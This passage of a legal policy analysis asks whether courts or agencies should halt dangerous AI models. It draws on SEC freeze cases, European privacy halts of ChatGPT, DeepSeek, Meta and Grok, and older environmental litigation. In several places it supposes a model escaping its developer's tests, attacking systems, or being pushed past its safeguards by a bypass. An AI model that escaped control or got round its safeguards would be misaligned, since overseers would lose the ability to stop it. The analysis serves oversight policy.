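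The fullest account of what followed is *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Digital Licensing et al* (2024), an 80-page opinion by Chief Judge Robert Shelby of the U.S. District Court for the District of Utah. He met the SEC's lawyers on the Friday, with nobody there for the other side, and began by saying he was prepared to deny their request. They had argued that the SEC needed to show only that it would probably win and that the wrong would probably happen again. Shelby replied that the ordinary four-factor test applied and that they had ignored three of the factors, including irreparable harm.

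Michael Welsh, the SEC's lead lawyer, offered to cover the missing factors aloud, and Judge Shelby took a break to think about it. During the break Laurie Abbott, a lawyer on the investigation, told Welsh about calls her colleagues had made to banks over the previous two days. When the hearing resumed, Welsh said the defendants had closed around 33 bank accounts in the last 48 hours. The SEC had also claimed that the defendants were moving money to the United Arab Emirates. These claims persuaded Shelby that the money was disappearing even during the hearing, and he signed the order that day.

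The order froze the assets of everyone named in the case and put DEBT Box and its subsidiaries under a receiver. Ballard Spahr's *Overreach and Misrepresentation* (2024), a law firm's account of the case, calls the damage from such an order "instantaneous and devastating", because the business stops and its customers panic before the company can reply.

The order lasted ten days or a little longer each time, and Shelby said each time that he expected to renew it unless somebody objected. Nobody did until 12 September, when DEBT Box asked him to dissolve it. He had renewed it three times by then, and he renewed it twice more while he heard from both sides. The order stood for 70 days. Rule 65(b) allows only 28 unless the target agrees to more, and Shelby seems to have treated silence as consent.

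The defendants took the SEC's case apart claim by claim:

| What the SEC told the judge | What the evidence showed |
|---|---|
| The defendants had closed about 33 accounts in the previous 48 hours | No account closed in July 2023. In all, 24 had closed over several years, and banks had closed at least 12 of them |
| iX Global had closed its US accounts in June and removed over $720,000 | The bank closed the accounts, and the money went to a credit union in Sandy, Utah |
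| The defendants were moving investors' money overseas | The SEC knew of no transfer to the Emirates after December 2022 |
| DEBT Box was moving to the Emirates to escape US securities law | An executive had answered a viewer's question on YouTube by praising Abu Dhabi's clearer rules. DEBT Box argued that it had moved over a year earlier |
| The defendants had blocked investigators from their social media pages | The staff could not open some pages from an SEC account, and guessed why |

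Much of this information was in the SEC's files when it asked for the order. The SEC's accountant had traced the iX Global money to the Utah credit union in a statement attached to the request. A judge who has a thick file to read and a lawyer describing an emergency is unlikely to find such a detail on his own, and nobody in the room that Friday had a reason to point it out.

Abbott knew as soon as Welsh spoke that he had misreported what she told him. She had little court experience and was afraid to interrupt, and afterwards she didn't think the mistake mattered. Welsh found out in September, when he read DEBT Box's motion and asked the staff. In its written reply, the SEC did not correct his statement. It claimed staff had learned of accounts "drained of assets" just before the hearing, and called this consistent with what Welsh had told the judge. Shelby considered this reply the starkest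 evidence of bad faith.

Shelby dissolved the order on 6 October. In December the SEC's enforcement chief, Gurbir Grewal, apologized and ordered training for the staff, but the agency argued that it had not meant to mislead anyone and that the government's legal immunity protected it from a fine. In March 2024 Shelby rejected both arguments. He found that the SEC had committed a "gross abuse of the power entrusted to it by Congress" and made it pay the legal costs that the order had caused. These came to $1.8 million, according to *SEC Ordered to Pay $1.8M in Attorney Fees* (2024) by Morrison Cohen, the law firm that represented DEBT Box. Shelby dismissed the lawsuit in May on the condition that the SEC bring any new case to him.

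CoinDesk's *SEC to Shutter Office Behind Failed DEBT Box Crypto Lawsuit* (2024) reported that Welsh and a colleague, Joseph Watkins, had resigned in April. In June the SEC announced that it would close the Salt Lake City office, citing "significant attrition" (Fortune, 2024). Shelby found that the SEC had no evidence of an emergency, but he never decided whether DEBT Box had defrauded anyone.

### Would the SEC have done better alone?

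Shelby's first reaction to the request was right, and he changed his mind only after Welsh made a false statement. If the SEC had been able to freeze the accounts by its own order, the staff would have had to convince only their superiors, who had already approved the written request with most of the faulty claims in it, so the freeze would almost certainly have gone ahead. The freeze might also have been harder to undo. Welsh's statement was in a court transcript, so DEBT Box could quote it and prove it wrong, but the same claim in an internal memo might never have become public.

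Shelby also corrected the error fairly quickly, ending the freeze 24 days after DEBT Box's motion. A developer that challenged a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act could wait 30 days for a decision from the same secretary who had signed it.

That is the best defense of the court route in this case, but it leaves much unexplained. For more than six weeks the judge's supervision achieved nothing. The order's ten-day limit should have made the SEC prove its case again every ten days, but the judge renewed the order because nobody had complained. People whose money is frozen may struggle to hire a lawyer, which could be one reason the complaint took so long. The case also came to light because these defendants fought. Welsh's certificate cited the earlier Utah cases as a reason to trust the SEC, but nobody knows whether the evidence in those cases was any better.

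A $1.8 million sanction would not protect an AI developer. iX Global asked the court to make the SEC repay its business losses, but Judge Shelby awarded only legal and receivership costs. A large developer could lose that much in the first few hours of a halt. The two resignations probably worry government lawyers more than the money does, but they face that risk only when they have to make their claims to a judge.

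A phone call to the defendants would have helped most. The bank's letter showing that it had closed the iX Global accounts would have disproved one claim in minutes. The SEC had a respectable reason not to call, because it believed the defendants would hide the money, but that reason would rarely apply to an AI developer.

The first section's invented example helps estimate the value of calling before halting a system. If one alarm in ten is genuine, an hour on the phone allows about $21 million of damage when the alarm is genuine, or about $2 million on average across all alarms. At $20 million a day, a mistaken halt as long as the DEBT Box freeze would cost $1.4 billion, so the call is worth making even if it prevents only one in 600 such mistakes. If mistaken halts last two days, it has to prevent about one in 17, which still seems achievable. If a model could do most of its damage within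 that hour, officials would do better to halt it first and call immediately afterwards.

### Thirty-seven orders in a row

In November 1973 the SEC suspended trading in shares of Canadian Javelin, a mining company on the American Stock Exchange, apparently because the company had put out misleading press releases. A suspension could last at most ten days (the limit is now ten business days), but the SEC kept issuing new orders until January 1975. Three months later, while Canadian police were investigating whether someone had manipulated the share price, the SEC began again and issued 37 orders in a row, which kept the shares off the market until May 1976. Altogether, investors could not trade them for about 26 of 29 months.

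Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 of the shares, took the SEC to court and argued the case himself. The SEC offered him a hearing, and the appeals court sent him away to have it, but when he asked for the hearing he didn't get it. According to the opinions in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Securities & Exchange Commission v. Sloan* (1978), the SEC's notices repeated a single sentence saying that the public interest required the suspension. The only exception came after Sloan had filed his request. To get the hearing, he had to state under oath why the SEC's conclusions were wrong, although the SEC had not told him what they were. Justice William Brennan called this "obscurantism run riot", and mentioned another company whose shares the SEC had suspended for up to 13 years.

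All nine U.S. Supreme Court justices ruled against the SEC. The Court held that the agency can suspend a stock for at most ten days for any one set of circumstances, however often it decides that the danger continues. The majority saw the suspension as a stopgap while the SEC prepares another measure, such as a request for a restraining order. The SEC had complained that going to court takes time and evidence. The majority replied that Congress evidently thought ten days was enough to collect the evidence, and that the SEC had sued Canadian Javelin when it issued the first suspension. Justice Harry Blackmun agreed with the result but was less sure about the law, because Congress had known of the repeated suspensions in 1964 and had not objected.

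The SEC may well have been right about Canadian Javelin. SEC staff called the company a "chronic violator", and the majority conceded that it had a history of "sailing close to the wind". But shareholders who had done nothing wrong could not sell for two years, and no one outside the SEC checked whether the restriction was still necessary.

The Sloan case, like DEBT Box, began with a ten-day order that stayed in force because renewing it took hardly any new evidence. A short deadline therefore did not by itself limit how long a mistake lasted, whether a judge or an agency issued the order. When DEBT Box objected, a judge examined the evidence within weeks. But Sloan had to take his objection to the agency that had issued the orders, and the Supreme Court ruled four and a half years after the first one.

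Since then the ten-day limit has mostly held. This favors agency orders, because an agency's mistakes do less harm if the limit is firm and a court will enforce it. *Sloan* would not help a developer halted under the FRONTIER Act, though, because the Court objected only that Congress had not clearly authorized renewals, and the bill expressly allows them.

The SEC had stopped suspending the shares by the time the appeals court ruled, and courts do not usually decide disputes that are over. The justices decided this one because the orders were too short to challenge in time and the SEC might well do the same thing to Sloan again. If the AI Kill Switch Act leaves ordinary court review in place, a developer that expected another halt could make the same argument about an order that expired before a judge reviewed it.

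### The Telegram launch

The messaging company Telegram raised $1.7 billion in 2018 by selling a cryptocurrency that did not exist yet. It promised to deliver the tokens, called Grams, by the end of October 2019, when their network was due to start. The SEC thought Grams were securities, like shares, which Telegram should have registered before selling. On 11 October the SEC (2019) announced that it had sued and already had a restraining order. Telegram had sold about 2.9 billion Grams to 171 buyers, including more than a billion to 39 buyers in the United States. Judge Kevin Castel in Manhattan barred the company from delivering any Grams and ordered it to preserve its documents, according to Pryor Cashman's *SEC Obtains Temporary Restraining Order Against Telegram Cryptocurrency Offering*.

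Telegram probably had no notice of the request. *SEC obtains emergency order against Telegram's ICO* (Duhaime, 2019), a lawyer's blog post from the same day, describes the application as ex parte. SiliconANGLE's *SEC obtains temporary restraining order against Telegram's token sale* (2019) reports that the company told reporters it was "surprised and disappointed" by the lawsuit. Neither source settles the matter, since a company can be surprised by a lawsuit it heard about shortly before. Telegram did know the SEC was interested, because by its own account it had spent 18 months seeking the agency's views on the project.

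If the SEC gave Telegram no warning, it had little need for secrecy, because the launch was almost three weeks away and a few days' notice would have left time for a hearing. Any lack of notice did little harm, though, because within about a week Telegram agreed to hold back the Grams until a hearing in February 2020, and both sides then argued the case in full. Castel granted a preliminary injunction on 24 March. Telegram abandoned the project in May, and in June it agreed to return $1.2 billion to the buyers and pay a penalty of $18.5 million.

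The judge's task was easier than it would be in most AI cases, because the facts that mattered were in Telegram's contracts and marketing, and the two sides disagreed mainly about how the law applied to them. The SEC also knew in advance when the Grams would be issued. It worried that buyers would immediately resell them to the public, after which no court could reverse the sales. Publishing the weights of an AI model, the files that let anyone run it, is irreversible in the same way. If officials learn of a planned release two or three weeks ahead, a judge has time to hear both sides before it happens, so going through an agency saves no time that matters. There is no time for such a hearing when a model is already running and attacking someone.

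Castel's order, issued in Manhattan, stopped the launch in every country. After the injunction, Telegram asked for permission to deliver Grams to non-American buyers. Castel refused on 1 April 2020 because those buyers could resell to Americans.

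## AI systems already halted outside the United States

Since 2023, regulators in other countries have used both court injunctions and agency orders against AI companies, mostly to protect personal data. In the European Union, Article 58 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets each country's data-protection authority limit or ban a company's use of personal data. A chatbot can't answer without processing what its users type, so a ban on processing their data is in practice a ban on the chatbot.

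Countries differ in how their authorities use this power urgently. Italy's authority, the Garante, issues the order itself. Ireland's Data Protection Commission normally has to finish an inquiry before it can order anything, but section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 lets it ask the High Court in Dublin to stop the processing if it can't wait. Brazil's authority, the ANPD, issues orders under the country's own privacy law, much as the Garante does.

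| | Who decided | How fast it took effect | What stopped | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | The Garante's chair | About a day after he signed | The service in Italy | OpenAI met seven conditions and returned after 28 days |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | ANPD | At once on paper, with extra time to prove compliance | AI training on Brazilians' data | ANPD approved a compliance plan after 59 days |
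| X, Ireland, 2024 | No one, because X gave the court a promise | Two days after the regulator went to court | Training of the Grok chatbot on some Europeans' posts | X made the promise permanent after four weeks |
| DeepSeek, Italy, 2025 | The Garante's board | The app left the stores a day before the order, but the website stayed open | New downloads | The order has no end date |
| Meta, Germany, 2025 | A court in Cologne | It ruled the day after the hearing | Nothing | The court refused the request |

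### ChatGPT in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, learned of this from the press. On 30 March its chair, Pasquale Stanzione, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy, without convening the other three members of the board. An internal rule lets the chair do this in urgent cases, but the order lapses unless the board ratifies it within about 30 days. The board ratified this one on 8 April.

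The order, Garante (2023), gave four reasons: OpenAI didn't tell people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training on it, produced false information about them, and didn't check users' ages. Stanzione did not mention the bug, and the problems he listed had existed since ChatGPT launched four months earlier. Benedetto (2023) quotes and replies to a mailing-list message in which Carlo Blengino, an Italian lawyer, complained that nobody outside the authority knew why the matter was so urgent. If the Garante had needed a restraining order from a judge, the judge would probably have asked its lawyers to explain the urgency.

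OpenAI obeyed the Italian order within about a day. According to *ChatGPT banned over data privacy* (Casilli, 2023), Italians could still use ChatGPT on 31 March until Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, withdrew it that evening. Altman wrote that "we think we are following all privacy laws", and the company refunded Italian subscribers, according to Telangana Today. Ignoring the order was a crime punishable by three months to two years in prison, but OpenAI also had a large European market to lose.

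OpenAI could have challenged the order in court within 60 days, but it negotiated instead. The two sides met by video on 5 April. On 11 April, the Garante set nine conditions in its *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) and promised to suspend the halt once OpenAI met the first seven. Those seven required a clear notice about training, forms for objecting to it and for correcting or deleting false information, and a check on users' ages. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April (Chan, 2023, *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands*). At that point, it was still studying how to correct what the model produced about people, and the age check relied on users typing in their date of birth.

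None of the nine conditions concerned the kind of bug that had started the inquiry. A company whose product is off the market will accept many demands to get it back, so an agency that halts a model for one reason can use the halt to obtain changes it wanted anyway. Italians probably gained from the changes, but a Commerce secretary could use the same leverage to obtain concessions unrelated to the danger. The FRONTIER Act limits this somewhat by requiring the secretary to state in each order the conditions for lifting it.

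The four weeks are also a guide to how long a halt lasts when both sides want it to end. If a mistaken halt in the first section's invented example lasted 28 days, at least about 36% of alarms would have to be genuine for halting first to be worthwhile.

### What the Rome court decided

The Garante continued its inquiry and fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) shows that cooperation had gone badly by then. One of the nine conditions was a public information campaign whose content the authority had to approve, but OpenAI bought newspaper space and gave an interview without asking first, and the authority objected.

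OpenAI sued over the fine. In February 2025 a judge in Rome set a hearing on its request to suspend the fine, and she granted the request 37 days later, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full sum. Those 37 days were longer than ChatGPT was off the market in Italy, though a court might decide a request to lift a halt faster than one about money.

The judge annulled the fine on 18 March 2026. She based the judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), entirely on which country's authority was in charge. Under the GDPR, a company with one main base in the EU deals with a single lead authority. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as that base in February 2024, after the Italian case began but before it ended. The judge held that the Garante should then have sent the file to Ireland. PPC Land (2026) reported that two legal scholars, Theodore Christakis and Giulio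 Monga, pointed out that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. More than three years after the halt, no court has decided whether ChatGPT was breaking the law.

OpenAI's move to Dublin affected the fine and also put ChatGPT under the Irish data protection authority, which must go to a judge to get an urgent halt. The Rome judge noted an exception in Article 66 of the GDPR, which still lets any national authority take provisional measures on its own territory for up to three months when it must act urgently. Italy could therefore temporarily halt ChatGPT again.

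### DeepSeek and the limits of an order

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a chatbot that millions of people downloaded within days, the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, moved faster than it had with OpenAI. On 28 January 2025 it asked DeepSeek what data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. By the next afternoon the app had disappeared from Italian app stores, according to ANSA's *DeepSeek disappears from Italy Google and Apple app stores* (2025). DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy, had removed the app there, and was not subject to European privacy law. On 30 January the Garante banned it from processing the data of anyone in Italy, with immediate effect.

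The Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) shows signs of haste. It dates DeepSeek's privacy policy to December 2025, ten months after the order. It also calls the ban "definitive" but describes it as lasting until the inquiry ends. Neither error mattered much, because DeepSeek didn't contest the details. It left its website open, and Italians who already had accounts could still log in.

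The Garante then wrote to an association of Italian internet providers, but it could not require them to block the site. Italian law lets officials order such blocks against pirated football and illegal betting, but not for privacy violations. Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* quotes the authority as saying that if it can't block an illegal service, "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures". A judge's order would have faced the same enforcement problem, since DeepSeek had no office, staff or bank account in Italy for a court to act on.

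Other officials got further by negotiating. In February 2025 South Korea's privacy regulator persuaded DeepSeek to suspend new downloads there, and the company restored them in late April after changing its practices. Italy's competition authority had accused DeepSeek of failing to warn users that its chatbot makes things up. The company promised clearer warnings and an Italian version of the service, according to The Star's *DeepSeek to customise namesake chatbot for Italian users following probe* (2026), although a year earlier it had denied being in the Italian market. The Italian privacy order was apparently still in force in July 2026, when the Garante listed it among its main actions of the previous year and did not mention lifting it.

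### Meta in Brazil

In June 2024 Meta changed its privacy policy in Brazil so that it could train AI on people's public posts. On 2 July, six days after the policy took effect, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered it to stop. Brazilian administrative law lets an agency act before hearing the other side when it sees an imminent risk. The ban covered all of Meta's products and included the data of people who didn't use them, according to Campos Thomaz's *ANPD orders precautionary suspension of processing of personal data for Meta AI* (2024).

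Meta faced a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it disobeyed the order, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. Meta earned that much in a few seconds. It asked ANPD to reconsider, and on 10 July the agency refused but gave it more time to prove that it had complied. A week later Meta also switched off its generative AI features in Brazil, although the order had stopped only the training. It may have done so out of caution, or to make users complain to the government.

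On 30 August ANPD suspended the ban after approving Meta's plan to notify users and let them object, according to Digital Policy Alert. The notices began on 3 September. Meta still could not train on the data of people under 18. Because ANPD only suspended the ban, it could presumably reinstate it if Meta broke the plan.

Ronaldo Lemos, of a technology think tank in Rio de Janeiro, told Fortune (2024) that Meta "was severely punished" for being the only large technology company to announce its plans in advance. He expected others to be less open as a result. This concern applies more strongly to AI safety than to privacy. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft depend on information about problems from inside the developer, and a company that expects its own reports to lead to a halt has a reason to write vaguer ones. Having a judge order the halt would not solve the problem, because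 the company loses its model either way. Heavy penalties for concealment, or some leniency for developers that report promptly, might help.

### X in the Dublin High Court

X, Elon Musk's social network, began using Europeans' public posts to train Grok on 7 May 2024 but did not let them opt out until mid-July. On 6 August the Irish Data Protection Commission used section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018 to ask the High Court to stop this use, the first time it had used the section in this way. Two days later X promised the court that it would stop using posts it had collected from European users between 7 May and 1 August, so the judge, Leonie Reynolds, did not have to rule.

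A promise to a court binds a company much as an injunction does, because breaking it is contempt. The regulator dropped the case on 4 September when X agreed to keep the promise permanently. In April 2025 the regulator opened a formal inquiry into whether the training was lawful, and it does not appear to have announced a decision.

The Irish regulator's court action against X took one day longer to bring a halt than the Garante's order took to remove ChatGPT, a trivial difference when X had already been training on the posts for three months. Both cases ended in an agreement after about four weeks. They differed mainly in what the regulators gained from the halt. The Garante obtained forms, notices and an age check, while the Irish regulator obtained only what it had sued for, and Grok stayed online throughout.

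### Meta in Cologne

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would start training AI on the public posts of adult users in the EU on 27 May. A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the higher regional court in Cologne for an injunction. The court heard both sides on 22 May and refused the injunction the next day.

In the quick assessment that urgent cases allow, the judges found that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and that its safeguards were sufficient. Meta used only public posts, had told users about the plan, and let them object. The Irish regulator, Meta's lead authority, had reviewed the plan and said shortly before the ruling that it would not block the training. Hamburg's data-protection authority had been preparing an urgent order against Meta but dropped it after the court ruled.

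Brazil's agency, the ANPD, had stopped a similar plan by Meta ten months earlier. The different outcomes don't necessarily show that judges are harder to convince than agencies, because Meta had improved its plan in between. It had postponed European training in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request, then spent most of a year revising its notices and objection form. The ANPD might well have accepted the 2025 version, which resembled the plan it approved.

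The Cologne case is stronger evidence that a court can rule in time if it hears of a plan early. Six weeks' notice was enough for a warning letter, a written request, a hearing and a judgment. A late request is much harder to win. A Dutch foundation asked another German court to stop the same training after it had begun, and in August 2025 the court refused because the foundation had waited too long to claim urgency. By then some posts had probably influenced Meta's models, and nobody knows how to remove that influence cleanly.

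### Grok's sexualized images and other halts

Around the end of 2025, X users used Grok to produce large numbers of sexualized images of real women, and some of children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026. Malaysia blocked it the next day, after X had responded to the Malaysian regulator's notices mainly by pointing to its user complaint system. Unlike the Garante, both governments could order internet providers to cut off access, so they did not need X's cooperation. Malaysia restored access on 23 January after X added safeguards, and Indonesia did so conditionally about a week later. The effect of the blocks is hard to judge because X was also under pressure from Britain, India, California and the European Commission when it limited Grok's image tools in mid-January.

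In March 2026 a judge in Amsterdam barred Grok from undressing people in images without their consent, with a penalty of €100,000 a day. The Dutch anti-abuse group Offlimits had brought the case. The order allowed the rest of Grok to keep running. Of these cases, this one comes closest to a judge halting a dangerous function of an AI system after hearing both sides, but the order came more than two months after the images had spread.

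Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered a provisional halt to Clothoff, an app built by a British Virgin Islands company to make nude images of clothed people. For general tools such as Grok and ChatGPT, it only warned users that making such images could break the law, according to its *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026). It also suspended face recognition at Milan's Linate airport because the system kept the biometric data of over 24,500 passengers in one central archive.

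Judges do not always keep politics out of these decisions. In July 2025, a court in Ankara blocked some of Grok's posts after the chatbot insulted President Erdoğan. People who favor using courts to stop AI systems are relying on judges to be independent of the government. Without that independence, a court may only make a political order look more respectable.

### Why a dangerous model would be harder to stop

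All the companies that could lose a valuable market obeyed or bargained. This is encouraging for both injunctions and agency orders, because most frontier developers would have even more to lose in the United States. But these companies only had to change a notice, add a form or leave out some data. A developer would have much more reason to resist if it believed that its model was safe and that a competitor would overtake it during a halt.

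The halts were also easy to carry out. OpenAI could block visitors from Italy while ChatGPT ran everywhere else. By contrast, the US directive of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for all users. Blocking a country's users would not stop a model from attacking that country's servers from abroad. Orders against training on certain posts, as in Brazil and Ireland, still let the company train on other data.

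These cases also didn't require anyone to settle a difficult technical question or predict what a model would do next. The Garante could read DeepSeek's privacy policy, and the Cologne judges could read Meta's notices. The harms mostly built up over months, so a delay of a day or two made little difference, and no regulator tried to stop a system within an hour. The Grok images are a partial exception, because each day the tool stayed on produced new victims. In that case, governments that could block the tool themselves acted much faster than the court.

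### Article 93 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can also ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission does not need a judge's approval to do this. The power took effect on 2 August 2026.

The Commission would normally get there in several steps:

1. It asks the provider for documents, or a panel of independent scientists warns it that a model may pose a serious risk.
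2. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for these models, evaluates the model under Article 92. It can hire outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code.
3. The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider of one of the most capable models offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the matter.
4. The provider gets at least ten working days to respond to a planned measure. The Commission can skip this in an emergency, but must then hear the provider as soon as possible afterwards and promptly review the measure.
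5. The Commission requests the measure. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The provider can sue in the EU's courts in Luxembourg, but the lawsuit does not suspend the measure unless a judge orders a suspension. Article 93 therefore lets an agency act before a court rules, though with weaker penalties than the FRONTIER Act's. A company with €50 billion in revenue could be fined €1.5 billion, but its executives would not face prison.

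The wording gives the Commission a lot of discretion. The Commission can demand that a provider reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a danger across the EU, but a withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". The written condition is therefore less strict for withdrawals and recalls, the harshest measures, although a court would probably require strong evidence to uphold one.

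Article 93 of the EU AI Act would be poorly suited to stopping a runaway model on a Friday night. Its remedies of restricting, withdrawing and recalling are meant for products on the market, and a model that escapes from a developer's internal tests may never have been put on the market. The text does allow a fast request, since the structured dialogue is optional and the ten-day period can be skipped. But the Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 in its first four months, so it is unclear whether a request would take days or a year.

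## Whether judges or agencies can assess an AI danger quickly

Deciding overnight whether a frontier model is about to cause a disaster would require answering a hard scientific question, and the person deciding would probably be a lawyer or a politician. None of the AI halts abroad depended on such a question.

### What someone would have to judge overnight

The evidence might be a test in which an outside evaluator gives a model 20 attempts to break into a simulated bank, and the model succeeds in six. The success rate is 30%, but with so few attempts the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. The evaluator may also have switched off safeguards that ordinary users would face, and a real bank has staff who might notice the intruder. A judge or agency could therefore learn little from the result about whether the model will do $1 billion of damage next week.

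The evidence might instead be a bypass of a model's safeguards, such as the contested one for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Officials would see a demonstration that worked, but the developer might reply that the bypass works one time in 50, or that the model only repeated what is in textbooks. The textbook reply could decide the case under the FRONTIER Act, because the U.S. House text excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside an AI model. Before halting a model for helping someone make a pathogen, the secretary would need a biologist to compare its answers with the published literature.

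The evidence might also be logs of what a model did. If an engineer told the model to "find a way in" without saying where to stop, the logs may not show whether it escaped or followed a careless instruction. The FRONTIER Act covers a cyberattack by a model only if the model acted with "no meaningful human oversight or intervention", so someone would have to decide whether an engineer glancing at the screen once an hour counts as meaningful oversight. The developer also keeps the logs, so a judge or official would depend on the developer to hand over all of them.

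### Reserve Mining: nine months of evidence and two days

Reserve Mining processed iron ore at Silver Bay, Minnesota, and discharged about 67,000 tons of waste rock into Lake Superior every day. The federal government sued in February 1972 over water pollution. In June 1973 the case turned to public health, because the waste contained fibers that resembled asbestos. The government argued that people in Silver Bay were breathing the fibers and people in Duluth were drinking them.

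Judge Miles Lord heard more than 100 witnesses over 139 days of trial, according to *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974), a decision of the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. Scientists he appointed helped him evaluate the testimony and supervised studies of fibers in the air, the water and the bodies of Duluth residents who had died, according to the Eighth Circuit's 1975 decision. Lord closed Reserve Mining's plant, which employed about 3,000 people, on Saturday 20 April 1974. The Eighth Circuit let it reopen that Monday.

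In June the appeals judges explained why they thought the company would probably win on the health question. Nobody could say how many fibers people were taking in. Arnold Brown, the main court-appointed expert, testified that the counts could be at least nine times too high or too low. Nobody knew how many fibers were dangerous either. Brown agreed that some level was probably safe, but said, "I haven't the foggiest idea, Your Honor, as to what that level might be". The measured level in Silver Bay's air was about an eightieth of what the law then allowed in workplaces. Tissue from people who had drunk Duluth's water for at least 15 years contained almost no fibers.

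A commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter (1974) accused the appeals judges of picking out the testimony that hurt the government, and thought there were good reasons to doubt the tissue study. But both courts had largely the same evidence, and more science would not have settled their disagreement that spring. They disagreed mainly about who should bear the risk while the facts were unknown. Lord would not let people go on breathing and drinking the fibers when the company had no plan to stop, and the appeals judges would not put 3,000 people out of work over a danger that nobody had shown. Congress can settle who bears the risk in advance by specifying how strong the evidence of an AI danger has to be, whether a judge or an official decides.

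The compromise took much longer. The June order let the plant stay open for 70 days on condition that the company promptly plan a cleanup, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. United States* (1974). In *Reserve Mining Co. v. EPA* (1975), the full Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction but changed its terms to give the company time to move its waste onto land. In January 1976 the appeals court removed Lord from the case for bias and for deliberately disregarding its earlier ruling. In the same order, it directed the Army Corps of Engineers to supply safe drinking water, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976). The company stopped dumping in the lake in 1980. Later studies found no clear rise in cancer among Duluth residents.

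Lord's own experts gave both courts their most useful evidence, which is encouraging for the court route. But the evidence took nine months to collect, and the judge who knew it best lost the neutrality that is supposed to justify using a judge. The appeals court's quick decision was also less risky than it would be for an AI model, because asbestos usually takes decades to cause cancer and a few more weeks of exposure added little harm. If an appeals court allowed a dangerous model back on after two days, the model could do all of its damage before the full hearing. Courts can suspend both injunctions and final agency orders, so this could happen on either route.

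### Ethyl: should judges check the science?

In 1973 EPA ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline in stages. Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, sued, arguing that EPA had not proved that lead from cars was making anyone ill. A panel of the federal appeals court in Washington agreed, two to one. In *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1976), the full court reversed that decision, five to four. The majority held that a law covering emissions that "will endanger" the public lets EPA act on a significant risk before it can prove harm, and that a lower chance of harm is enough when the harm would be more severe. A court might well read the FRONTIER Act's phrase "foreseeable and material risk" in the same way.

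Judges David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal both voted for EPA but disagreed about how judges should review technical cases. Bazelon thought it was "dangerously unreliable" for "technically illiterate judges" to check scientific evidence. He wanted courts to check that the agency had listened to its critics and explained its reasons, and to leave the science to scientists. Leventhal replied that judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the agency had acted reasonably. Otherwise, he thought, court review would be a formality, even though Congress had given agencies so much power on the assumption that courts would check them.

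Courts have mostly followed Leventhal. In *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally cannot make agencies follow procedures that Congress did not require, which made Bazelon's approach harder. Any special procedure for AI emergencies would therefore have to be in the statute.

Neither Bazelon's approach nor Leventhal's suits an emergency request for a restraining order. Both judges were reviewing an agency that had studied lead for years and written down its reasons. A judge on the court-first route would have sworn statements a few hours old, no agency procedure to check, and no time to learn how testers measure a model's abilities. A judge reviewing an agency's order a week or two later could use either approach, because the agency would have had time to write down its evidence.

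In the case on lead in gasoline, the cautious decision looks right today. The average lead level in Americans' blood fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead. But the judges had more than two years to consider the rule, and they still divided almost evenly.

### The black-hole lawsuits

In 2008 several people asked courts to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator under the French-Swiss border, because they feared it would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. No judge ruled on whether the collider was safe. Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in the United States without a lawyer. Judge Helen Gillmor in Hawaii dismissed their case because the US government's share in the project was too small for American environmental law to apply, though she wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists". The European Court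 of Human Rights rejected a similar request in a short email that gave no reasons.

Johnson (2009), then a law professor at the University of North Dakota, asked in *The Black Hole Case* what a judge could have done if one of these lawsuits had gone ahead. Johnson argued that the usual tools would fail because a judge could not follow the physics and the experts all had a stake in the answer. Most of the people who understood the collider depended on the field for their careers, while the critics feared for their lives. The judge could not rely on what physicists generally accepted either, because the plaintiffs claimed that physicists as a group had misjudged the risk.

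The same problem would arise with AI, since many of the people who know frontier models well work for a developer, used to work for one, or own shares in one. A judge would have one advantage over the judge in the collider case, because an evaluator can test a model on an isolated computer, whereas nobody could test the collider's safety without turning it on. The isolation may fail, though, as the July break-in at Hugging Face showed.

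Johnson also showed how little a cost-benefit analysis can settle. The judge and economist Richard Posner had done one for an older collider on Long Island. He put its research benefits at $2.1 billion and its costs at $1.7 billion. He then assumed a one-in-10-million chance each year, for ten years, of a disaster costing $500 trillion, which added an expected cost of $500 million and left a net loss of $100 million. Johnson raised the benefits to $3 billion and lowered the cost of the disaster to $180 trillion, figures he thought were just as reasonable, and got a net gain of $1.1 billion.

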